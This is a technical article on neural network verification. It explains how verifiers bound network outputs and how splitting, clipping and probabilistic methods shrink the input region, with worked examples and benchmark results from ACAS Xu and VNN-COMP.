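# Input-space reduction for neural network verification

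## What a verifier checks and how the input region can be shrunk

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover them all, and a network can fail on an input that lies between two tested ones. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs, and they slow down steeply as the set grows. Input-space reduction means giving the verifier a smaller or simpler set to check. Some reductions still let the verifier prove the original statement, some do so only if a further fact about the network is true, and some let it prove only a weaker statement.

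### The verification problem

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another by alternating two operations. A linear step computes weighted sums of the numbers, using fixed weights, and adds a constant to each sum. An activation function then acts on each result z separately. A very common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one such unit, and it is active when its z is positive and inactive when its z is negative.

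A verification problem consists of a network f, an input region X and a property. The claim is that f(x) satisfies the property for every x in X. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes the region as a precondition and the property as a postcondition, as computer scientists do for ordinary programs. A single counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output violates the property, refutes the claim.

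Two kinds of region are common. One is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each sensor value. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks. Property 1 covers inputs where the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more.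 The two angles are unrestricted. For every input in this region, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.

The other common region is a small ball around one image. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The region contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1, and the property is that the network still assigns the same digit. Researchers call this local robustness. Measured this way, the ball is also a box, with 784 dimensions, each at most 0.2 wide. The aircraft box has five dimensions, some of which cover the sensor's full range.

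A verifier can return "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Both definitions assume exact arithmetic, so rounding in real software can break these guarantees. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, classify verification methods as complete or incomplete. Incomplete methods approximate the network and scale better, while complete methods can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard, so a complete method that is always fast is unlikely to exist. A complete verifier with a time limit of, say, two minutes can still stop without an answer.

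### Bounding the output over a whole region

A verifier cannot run the network on infinitely many inputs, so most verifiers compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole region. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with an interval.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the two rules that interval bound propagation needs. For a linear step with weights W and constants b, if the incoming intervals have centres μ and radii r, the outgoing intervals have centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. For a ReLU, the new end points are the ReLU of the old ones, because the ReLU never decreases as its input grows.

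A small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows the calculation. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], and the property to verify is that output y₁ is at least as large as output y₂.

1. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both have centre 0 and radius 2, so both lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 2].
2. The second layer computes z₁ + 3z₂ and −z₁ + 2z₂. The centres are 4 and 1 and the radii 4 and 3, which gives [0, 8] and [−2, 4]. After the ReLUs, z₃ lies in [0, 8] and z₄ in [0, 4].
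3. The outputs are y₁ = z₃, which lies in [0, 8], and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄, which lies in [−20, 0]. No value of y₁ is below 0 and no value of y₂ is above it, so the property holds for every input in the box.

The method is sound because each interval contains every value that the network can produce at that point. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But the intervals are often too wide. The largest value z₁ + 3z₂ can take is 6, but the intervals give 8. Reaching 8 would require z₁ and z₂ to both be 2, but z₁ is 2 only when x₂ = 1, and z₂ is 2 only when x₂ = −1. The calculation treats z₁ and z₂ as unrelated although both depend on the same inputs. This is the dependency problem, and the resulting gap between the computed limits and the true values is the over-approximation error. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, in which a network that computes x + (−x) always returns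 0, but intervals give [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1].

Linear bounds reduce this error. The verifier bounds each neuron's value in the region from below and above with two linear functions of the network's inputs. Linear steps add no error to these bounds, and neither do neurons that are active throughout the region or inactive throughout it. Only an unstable neuron, whose z ranges from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, needs an approximation. Kwiatkowska and Zhang bound its output from below by αz, for any α from 0 to 1, and from above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. After the last layer, the verifier gets the upper limit by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the upper function largest, and the lower limit by minimizing the lower function in the same way. In the small network, this gives an upper limit of 7 on z₁ + 3z₂, compared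 with 8 from intervals and a true maximum of 6. For x + (−x), the terms cancel and the result is exactly 0.

### Why a smaller region is easier

The error depends on the width of the region. For x in [l, u], interval arithmetic bounds x + (−x) between l − u and u − l. The true value is 0, so each bound is off by the width of the region, and halving the region halves the error. Linear bounds behave similarly. If an unstable neuron's z runs from −w to w, the upper line is at most w/2 too high, at z = 0. If a cut leaves z on one side of zero, the error from that neuron disappears. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives the general reason. A network with finitely many layers is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and for such functions the dependency error falls as the intervals narrow.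 Depth increases the error because each layer takes the previous layer's loose intervals as input, as *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) stresses.

Complete verifiers also pay for width. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues built, solves the problem exactly and tries a neuron's active and inactive cases separately where it has to. Tighter limits let it settle some neurons without trying both cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues measured local robustness around five points on one ACAS Xu network, for five sizes of region. Two of the points gave these results:

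| Largest change in each input | Point 5 | Point 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proved in 6 s | proved in 57 s |
| 0.025 | proved in 221 s | proved in 609 s |
| 0.05 | proved in 1,331 s | counterexample in 24 s |
| 0.075 | proved in 4,344 s | counterexample in 239 s |
| 0.1 | proved in 14,560 s | counterexample in 135 s |

At point 5, a region ten times as wide in each input took about 2,400 times as long to check. These times are from a 2017 prototype. Current verifiers are far faster, but a single pass over the whole region still often fails.

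The evidence for that comes from VNN-COMP, an international competition of neural network verifiers held yearly since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools.

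The ACAS Xu benchmark in that competition has 186 problems: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple looked for counterexamples and then computed linear bounds over the whole input region without splitting it. It proved 54 of the 139 problems that the other three tools proved. The strongest tools add branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts wherever the bounds are too loose. Splitting the input region works well with five inputs, but according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), its efficiency drops drastically as the number of inputs rises.

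### A one-variable example and three kinds of reduction

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so its largest value on [−1, 1] is 1. Interval bound propagation cannot prove even the weaker claim that f(x) is at most 1.5 on this interval. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so it bounds each ReLU by [0, 1] and their sum by [0, 2]. The upper bound exceeds 1.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

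Linear bounds would settle this case without shrinking the input region. They give ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x and ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x, and these upper bounds add up to 1. The example therefore shows a problem with interval bounds, but the SuperSimple result shows that linear bounds have the same problem on real networks.

If we cut the region at 0, then on [0, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the sum is at most 1. On [−1, 0] the two terms swap ranges, and the sum is again at most 1. The claim holds on both halves, which together contain the whole region, so the original claim holds. This reduction preserves the claim because the verifier still deals with every input, and it helps because the bounds on each part are tighter. The only requirement is that the parts form a cover, a collection of regions that together contain all of X. The parts can overlap, as the halves here do at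 0, but they can't leave a gap, because a counterexample could lie inside it.

A second way is to check only [0, 1]. Changing the sign of x swaps the two terms of f, so f(−x) = f(x), and every input in [−1, 0] has the same output as its mirror image in [0, 1]. The conclusion therefore covers all of [−1, 1]. The symmetry is a side condition, a fact that somebody must prove before the smaller check settles the original claim. The function g(x) = ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x) lacks this symmetry. Its interval limit on [0, 1] is also 1, but g(−1) = 2. A verifier that assumed g was symmetric would report a false property as proved, so it would be unsound.

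The side condition also concerns the region. If the claim were about [−2, 1], the network f would still be symmetric, but checking only [0, 1] would miss x = −2, where f is 2.

Finally, suppose the verifier checks only [0, 0.5]. The interval limit is 0.5, and the check passes easily. This proves that f(x) is at most 1.5 for x between 0 and 0.5, which is a narrowed claim, meaning a true statement about fewer inputs than the original question covered. It doesn't prove anything about x = 0.8, and the faulty network g passes the same check. The difference can matter in a real network. For point 1 in the table above, Reluplex proved robustness for changes of up to 0.025 but found a counterexample for changes of up to 0.05.

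The same smaller check can fall under either heading. Checking half of the region settles the original claim if a proof of symmetry covers the other half, and otherwise settles only a narrower claim. Narrowing can still be sensible. Albarghouthi points out that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise whose classification nobody cares about, and a proof about realistic images may be more useful than a failed attempt to cover every possible image. But leaving inputs out then depends on an argument about which inputs will occur, which the verifier has not checked.

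A verifier can, however, refute a property by searching only part of X, because any counterexample there is also a counterexample for X. Katz, Barrett and colleagues describe a shortcut for Reluplex that slightly shrinks a variable's allowed range to fix a neuron as active or inactive. Any counterexample in the smaller problem is valid for the original, but if the smaller problem has none, the original may still have one.

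## Splitting the input region into smaller boxes

Input splitting cuts the input region into smaller boxes and verifies each box separately. If the boxes cover the region and every box is verified, the original claim holds, as with the cut at 0 in the absolute-value example. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### The splitting loop

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of branch and bound. They first convert every property into the requirement that a network's single output g be positive on the whole region. To prove y > −5, for example, they add a final linear layer that computes g = y + 5. When several inequalities must all hold, g is the smallest of the amounts by which they hold, or the largest if any one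 of them is enough.

With the property in this form, input splitting works as follows.

1. Put the whole region X on a list.
2. If the list is empty, report the property as proved. Otherwise take a box B off the list.
3. Compute a guaranteed lower limit on g over B. If it is above zero, every input in B satisfies the property, so go back to step 2.
4. Run the network on a few inputs from B. If g is zero or negative for any of them, report that input as a counterexample and stop.
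5. Choose one dimension, cut B in half along it, put both halves on the list and go back to step 2.

The loop is sound because, between steps, every input in X lies either in a box on the list or in a box that the verifier has already proved. This is true at the start, when the list contains X itself. A cut keeps it true because the two halves together make up B. So when the list is empty, the proved boxes cover X.

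Their running example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −2 and 2. The network computes y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), which equals −|x₁ + x₂|, and the task is to prove y > −5. The true minimum is −4. With interval bounds, the loop gives these results on the whole region and on its right half:

| x₁ | x₂ | Lower limit on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −8 | cut x₁ at 0 |
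| 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −6 | cut x₂ at 0 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −4 | none, proved |
| 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | −4 | none, proved |

The loop treats the left half the same way, so it computes bounds for seven boxes, four of which form the final cover. Linear bounds would give −4 on the whole region and need no cuts. Better bounds can to some extent replace more cuts, and the reverse, so much of designing a verifier is choosing a balance between them.

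Splitting a box helps most if the verifier then recomputes every neuron's bounds for the new box. Bunel and colleagues compared this with updating only the input bounds and keeping the old neuron bounds. Recomputing gave clearly tighter bounds, especially on a deep ACAS Xu network. Their program also processes the box with the smallest lower bound first, since that box is most likely to contain a counterexample.

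### How many boxes the loop needs

Suppose that on a box of width w, the computed lower bound on g is at most Cw below the true minimum, for some constant C. Suppose also that the property holds with margin m, meaning that g is at least m everywhere in X. The verifier then proves the property on any box for which Cw is less than m, so boxes of width about m/C are small enough. If X has width W in each of n dimensions, filling it takes about (CW/m)ⁿ of these boxes.

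Cutting every axis into ten pieces gives 10⁵ boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, which is manageable, but 10⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. A single cut per axis gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and still about 10²³⁶ for the image. The constant C can also grow with n. If the output adds up n terms and the bound on each is off by w, the total error is nw.

The formula is for a uniform grid, and the loop usually needs fewer boxes. It stops cutting wherever g is well above zero, because near an input x a box of width about g(x)/C is small enough. With linear bounds, the error also disappears on any box where no neuron switches between active and inactive. If the bound on a whole image region only narrowly fails, a few cuts may be enough however many pixels there are, but the verifier can't cut every pixel.

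Bunel and colleagues measured how the margin affects verification time on small networks, starting from one with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. They varied the margin from −10,000 to 10,000, where a negative margin means that the property is false. Properties with margins far from zero were easy, and those with margins near zero took much longer. More inputs and wider layers also increased the time. The set contained only 27 networks, and Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

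### When the margin is zero

When m = 0, the formula has no finite value, and the loop may never end. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x outputs 0 for every x, so the property that its output is at least 0 is true. But any error in the computed lower bound puts it below 0, which is too low to prove the property.

On a box from −a to b with 0 strictly inside, the best lower limit that linear bounds can give is −ab/(a + b), which is negative however small the box is. If the region is [−1, 2], repeated halving puts cuts at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, but never exactly at 0, so one box always has 0 inside it and the verifier never proves the property on that box. If the property were that the output is at least −0.01, the loop would finish after seven halvings, with eight boxes covering the region.

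The loop is guaranteed to end if the margin is positive, the error shrinks with the box, and the verifier keeps cutting every dimension. Without a margin, a cut that happens to fall at the right point can still end the loop, as a cut at 0 would here. If the verifier runs out of time, the user can try a slightly weaker property.

### Choosing which dimension to cut

The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. This takes almost no computation, but the rule depends only on the side lengths, so the verifier can waste cuts on an input that hardly affects the output.

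ReluVal, the verifier from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, to choose which side of a box to cut. It scores each side by multiplying a limit on the gradient by the side's width, which estimates how much the output can vary along that side. If a box has sides of 2 and 1, and the output changes at a rate of at most 1 along the longer side and at most 10 along the shorter one, the scores are 2 and 10, so ReluVal cuts the shorter side. Bunel and colleagues also describe a rule based on how strongly the limits on unstable neurons respond to each input's range.

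A third approach is to try a cut in every dimension and compare the results. BaBSB, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, cuts the box in half along each dimension, computes a quick lower bound on g for each half, and keeps the smaller of the two. It then picks the dimension where this value is highest. The quick bounds serve only to choose the cut, and the verifier computes tighter ones afterwards. Each decision takes 10 quick bounds with five inputs and 1,568 with 784, so the rule requires a lot of computation for images.

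On ACAS Xu, Bunel and colleagues compared BaBSB with BaB, an otherwise identical program that always cuts the longest side. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many boxes. It also spent less time on an average box (1.81 seconds, compared with 2.11 for BaB), despite the extra effort of choosing its cuts.

The longest-side rule, however, guarantees that every side keeps shrinking, because a side that the verifier never cuts eventually becomes the longest. BaBSB gives no such guarantee, because it may keep cutting the same few dimensions forever. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) found that a variant of BaBSB was fastest in their tests, but their proof of completeness does not cover it. They restored the guarantee by cutting the longest side at every k-th level of the search, and the speed stayed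 about the same.

### Cutting inputs or fixing neurons

Neuron splitting also divides the problem, but inside the network. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates one subproblem in which its z is at least 0 and another in which z is at most 0. Every input belongs to at least one subproblem, so proving both proves the original claim. One such split is enough in the zero-margin example above, because the network computes x − 0 − x for x ≥ 0 and 0 + x − x for x ≤ 0, and both equal 0.

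Splitting on k unstable neurons gives at most 2ᵏ subproblems, however many inputs the network has. If only 20 neurons are unstable on a small region around an image, that is about a million subproblems, compared with 10²³⁶ boxes from cutting each pixel's range once. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons but only five inputs, so the worst case for splitting on neurons is 2³⁰⁰ subproblems, and splitting the inputs looks better.

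Splitting an input narrows the limits on every layer, starting with the first, while fixing a neuron removes that neuron's own error but adds a condition on z. Ordinary bound propagation can't use this condition because it treats each neuron independently. β-CROWN, a method inside the competition verifier α,β-CROWN, gives each condition a numerical multiplier and tunes the multipliers to tighten the bound (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

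Bunel and colleagues ran input splitting and neuron splitting on the same problems, using one processor core. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB, which splits the input, solved 98.40% within an hour. Reluplex, which splits neurons, solved 79.26% within two hours, and BaBSB reached that share about a hundred times faster. Most of BaBSB's lead came from better bounds and a better choice of which dimension to split, and little of it came from splitting inputs instead of neurons. Bunel and colleagues also built reluBaB, a neuron-splitting program with tight bounds, and it performed about as well as BaB, an input-splitting program. Reluplex also ran on a different and possibly slower solver for linear programs.

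The next experiments used images of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, and two convolutional networks of 1,226 and 4,804 neurons. The baseline was MIPplanet, which passes the whole problem to a general-purpose optimisation program. On properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, BaBSB solved some but did much worse than MIPplanet, while four programs that split neurons (Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and reluBaB) solved none in that time. BaBSR, the neuron splitter that did well, ranks all unstable neurons with one quick calculation and uses fast, loose bounds. It beat MIPplanet on these problems and did best overall on the full set, although MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the smaller network.

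Later papers state the result more broadly. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call neuron splitting more effective for large networks. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, call it "far more efficient" than input splitting in high dimensions. Both cite Bunel and colleagues, whose digit experiment supports the claim for BaBSR but not for neuron splitting in general. Choosing the right neuron matters a great deal. Lu and Kumar trained a neural network to make the choice, which roughly halved both the number of subproblems and the running time compared with the best hand-written rule. Ferrari and colleagues add that each neuron split achieves less on larger networks, where many neurons are unstable.

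Input splitting does not always work best when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues built 81 TwinStream test problems with 5 to 25 inputs and strongly correlated neurons within each layer. The input-splitting methods BaB and BaBSB did worst on these, and MIPplanet did best.

Competition tools therefore tend to support splitting both inputs and neurons. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the teams' own descriptions of their tools. α,β-CROWN, which came first, can split either inputs or neurons, and in 2025 its team added a way to clip off parts of a box that need no further checking. PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, which came fourth, splits both at the same time. Its team entered it in nine benchmarks, including ACAS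 Xu and the image sets CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

### Reusing conflicts between boxes

A verifier can also cut the region into boxes and then split neurons inside each box. Normally it starts from scratch on every box, although neighbouring boxes often lead to the same dead ends. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) presents a way to avoid some of this repeated work.

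Suppose the verifier has shown that a box B contains no counterexample for which neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive. This combination is called a conflict. It also holds in every box inside B, because any counterexample in a smaller box is also in B. So when the verifier splits B, it can reuse the conflict in both halves. A conflict found only in the left half does not carry over to the right half, which contains different inputs.

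Elsaleh and colleagues store the conflicts in a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. At each neuron split, the solver compares the current choices with the stored conflicts. If the choices contain a conflict, the verifier skips that subproblem. If they are one choice short of a conflict, the remaining neuron has only one possible state. For example, if neuron 3 being active conflicts with neuron 7 being inactive, then once neuron 3 is active, neuron 7 must be active. Both steps are sound, so the final result still proves the original claim.

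They tested the idea in a verifier called Marabou, on problems from a spacecraft-docking system with four state variables. A training program called the verifier 680 times while learning a Lyapunov function, a kind of certificate that the spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. Marabou first spent 5 seconds on each problem. If that failed, it cut the widest dimension in half and gave each half 1.5 times as long, repeating this for up to 1,200 seconds in total. It solved 189 problems without a cut, which left 491 for the comparison.

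On those 491 problems, reuse lowered the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times. Marabou solved all 491 with reuse and 489 without it. The 189 easy problems took at most 5 seconds each, so including them would lower the speed-up only to about 1.88. The gain came from few conflicts. On average, the verifier recorded 7.9 conflicts, and they took effect 1.7 times.

All these problems come from one training run on one system, so the size of the gain may not carry over. A second test used nested balls of different sizes around the same handwritten digit. The verifier searched for the largest ball on which the network's answer stays the same, and conflicts from larger balls remained valid in smaller ones. The speed-up was 1.35, and Marabou finished 185 of 1,000 searches instead of 160.

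### Controllers in a feedback loop

A network that controls a vehicle or robot runs repeatedly. At each step, it takes the system's state as input and outputs an action, which changes the state for the next step. The property to verify is usually that from every starting state in a region, the system avoids unsafe states and reaches a goal within T steps. Verification is harder here because errors accumulate. If the verifier overestimates the set of possible states after one step, it starts the next step from a region that is too large.

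Akinwande and colleagues' verifier, CLIPPER, links the T steps into one large calculation and runs branch and bound on it. The physical equations can contain terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading, and CLIPPER encloses each of these between linear functions, as verifiers do with unstable neurons. It can then branch by splitting the region of starting states (ordinary input splitting), fixing a neuron, or splitting the state at a later step.

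Cutting a later state is sound, like any other cut, because the subproblems together cover all the paths. Every path's heading at step 15 is either at most some value c or at least c. The linear enclosures use a fixed grid, so if c falls between two grid lines, CLIPPER enlarges the parts to the nearest line, and they overlap harmlessly. To choose a cut, CLIPPER computes how strongly the final bound depends on each candidate and takes the one with the largest effect.

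The test used 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural network controllers. Eight of the specifications hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. It also computed the set of reachable states for the four false specifications, so Akinwande and colleagues count 10 of the 12 problems as solved. By the same count, CORA solved eight, immrax seven and three other tools four each. But CORA was faster on some problems, taking 13.3 seconds on the "unicycle", a simple model of a car, while CLIPPER took 79.1. All the tools analysed versions of the systems that move in discrete time steps, so the proofs do not cover the continuous motion between steps.

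A separate experiment measured the value of cutting later states. Akinwande and colleagues stopped the search after 96 subproblems and compared the volume of the final set of states, where smaller is better:

| System | Starting states only: time | Starting states only: volume | Any step: time | Any step: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 86.1 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 107.9 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

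The final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller, but the runs took 25% and 15% longer. The experiment fixed the number of subproblems, not the running time, so part of the gain might disappear if input splitting were given the extra time.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the 12 problems. Most of the error came from the physical equations, not the controllers. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, and only 7 were unstable in the first pass.

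### Probability bounds from a partly proved region

When the loop runs out of time, the property is guaranteed only in the boxes already proved. If the verifier has a probability distribution for the inputs, it can calculate how likely an input is to fall in those boxes and use this to compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that the property holds.

Boetius and colleagues do this in their program PV. It collects refuted boxes as well as proved ones. In a refuted box, the upper limit on g is below zero, so every input violates the property. (They count g = 0 as satisfying it.) The probability that the property holds is at least the total probability of the proved boxes, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the refuted ones. The difference between these limits is the total probability of the boxes still open. The boxes must not overlap here, apart from shared faces of probability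 zero, or the program would count some inputs twice.

Take the network that computes |x|, with x uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and the property |x| ≤ 1.2. The true probability is 0.6. Repeated halving gives these limits:

| Width of the smallest boxes | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |

Two boxes, around −1.2 and 1.2, always remain open. In ordinary verification, one such box would prevent a proof, but here it only leaves a gap equal to its probability, and the gap shrinks with every cut. Boetius and colleagues prove that the two limits converge, provided that g equals zero with probability zero. This condition fails if the network's output equals the threshold over a whole stretch of inputs. Moving the threshold slightly avoids this.

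PV takes the open boxes with the highest probability first, because settling them would narrow the gap most. It can handle an input with no upper limit by cutting at 1, then at 2, 4, 8 and so on until the remaining tail has almost no probability. PV must be able to calculate the probability of a box exactly, which is possible for many distributions. For correlated normal variables, it adds a linear step in front of the network so that the new inputs are independent.

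PV can be used to check fairness criteria such as demographic parity, which compares how often a network gives a positive decision, for example in hiring, to people from a disadvantaged group and to people from an advantaged group. A common requirement is that the ratio of the first rate to the second be at least 0.8. PV computes bounds on the probabilities in this ratio, combines them with interval arithmetic, and keeps splitting the input region until the bounds prove that the ratio is above or below 0.8. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the bounds converge to it and the search never ends, which is another case of the zero-margin problem.

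Random sampling could estimate the same probabilities much more simply, but it gives only a confidence interval, which may not contain the true probability. PV's limits are guaranteed to contain it if rounding errors are ignored, as Boetius and colleagues do. However, the relevance of these limits depends on the assumed input distribution, and a 99.9% probability of safety is a weaker result than a proof of safety for every input.

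On a set of small fairness problems with two or three inputs, PV solved four more than the earlier program FairSquare within a 15-minute limit. On the problems both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. On a robustness study of ACAS Xu, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with a published 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, which ran on more powerful hardware. Boetius and colleagues also made a harder set of eight fairness problems, based on income data, with one to eight inputs. PV solved seven of them within an hour.

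## Discarding the parts of the region already proved safe

When the lower bound on the output is zero or less anywhere in a box, the splitting loop splits the whole box, even if the bound is above zero on most of it. Several methods remove the proved part before continuing. This preserves the original claim because they remove only inputs already proved safe.

### Shrinking a box with a linear bound

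Suppose the property is g(x) > 0 and a·x + c is a linear lower bound on g over a box of inputs. The property holds wherever a·x + c > 0, so any counterexample in the box must satisfy a·x + c ≤ 0. Verifiers usually compute the bound's minimum over the box and discard the bound if that minimum isn't positive. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the bound as a constraint on the inputs that still need checking.

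The unproved part is usually not a box, and bound propagation is cheapest on boxes. Relaxed clipping therefore replaces the unproved part with the smallest box that contains it. To find how large input xᵢ can be when aᵢ is positive, the verifier sets every other input to the end of its range that makes aⱼxⱼ smallest, which leaves the most room for xᵢ:

new upper limit on xᵢ = (−c − the sum of the smallest values of aⱼxⱼ over all j ≠ i) / aᵢ

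The verifier keeps this upper limit on xᵢ if it is lower than the old one. If aᵢ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit on xᵢ instead, and if aᵢ is zero, the range of xᵢ doesn't change. If a·x + c is positive on the whole box, nothing is left to check.

For example, take the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] and the linear bound x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The unproved part is the triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, which covers an eighth of the square. In this triangle, x₁ is largest when x₂ = 0, so its new upper limit is 0.5, and the same holds for x₂. The clipped box is [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5], a quarter of the original area, and half of it is already proved. This proved share grows with the number of inputs. With five inputs, if the unproved part is where their sum is at most 0.5, the clipped box is 1/32 of the original, but only 1/120 of the clipped box is unproved.

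Using the same constraint again would change nothing. But the verifier can compute a new linear bound on the smaller box, which is usually tighter and may allow another clip. It can also update the limits on all the neurons quickly, by evaluating their stored linear bounds on the smaller box instead of propagating new ones through the network. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem and a new propagation can take 10 seconds.

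### Clipping after the split

Relaxed clipping has no effect if the unproved part touches every side of the box. If the unproved part of the unit square is where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.2, the corner already proved safe makes up 32% of the area. But the unproved part still includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), so clipping can't reduce the range of either variable.

If the verifier splits the square at x₁ = 0.5, x₁ is at least 0.5 in the right half, so x₂ can be at most 0.7 there and the verifier can discard the top 30% of that half. This is why Zhou and colleagues split a box before clipping its two children. The children lie inside the parent, so the parent's linear bound is valid on both and the verifier doesn't have to compute a new one.

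If a counterexample has to break several of the property's inequalities at once, it must satisfy all the corresponding constraints, so the verifier can use the tightest limit that any of them gives. If breaking one inequality is enough, combining the constraints this way could remove a real counterexample, so the verifier has to treat each inequality separately.

The order in which the verifier applies the constraints can also matter. Suppose that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.4 must both hold on the unit square. If the verifier applies each constraint to the original square, the upper limit on x₁ is 0.5. If it applies x₂ ≥ 0.4 first and then applies the other constraint to the smaller box, the limit falls to 0.1. Zhou and colleagues mainly apply the constraints independently, because a graphics processor can then handle them in parallel.

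### Complete clipping

In the first example, half of the clipped box is already proved safe, but the limits on the neurons must still hold there. Complete clipping computes these limits over only the unproved half, which is a triangle. Suppose a neuron has z = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2. Its largest value is 1.8 on the original square and 0.3 on the clipped box, so it is unstable on both. On the triangle, its largest value is −0.2, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5. The neuron is therefore inactive for every input not yet proved safe, and its approximation error disappears.

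A general-purpose solver for linear programs could find this maximum, but it would be too slow to run for many neurons in millions of subproblems. Complete clipping solves the dual problem instead, which has a single variable β ≥ 0 however many inputs there are. On the triangle, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is never positive, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) from z cannot make it smaller. The maximum of the result over the whole square is therefore a valid upper limit for z on the triangle. This maximum is easy to compute, because each input can be set to its best end separately:

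U(β) = max(0, 1 − β) + max(0, 2 − β) − 1.2 + 0.5β

| β | Upper limit on z |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 |

The graph of U consists of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, where the coefficient of one input reaches zero. Because U is convex, the verifier only has to sort these points and stop at the one where the slope changes from negative to positive. For a lower limit, let a·x + c be the neuron's lower linear bound, d·x + e ≤ 0 the constraint, and m and r the centre and radii of the box. The best lower limit is then the maximum over β ≥ 0 of

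(a + βd)·m − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βdⱼ| rⱼ + c + βe

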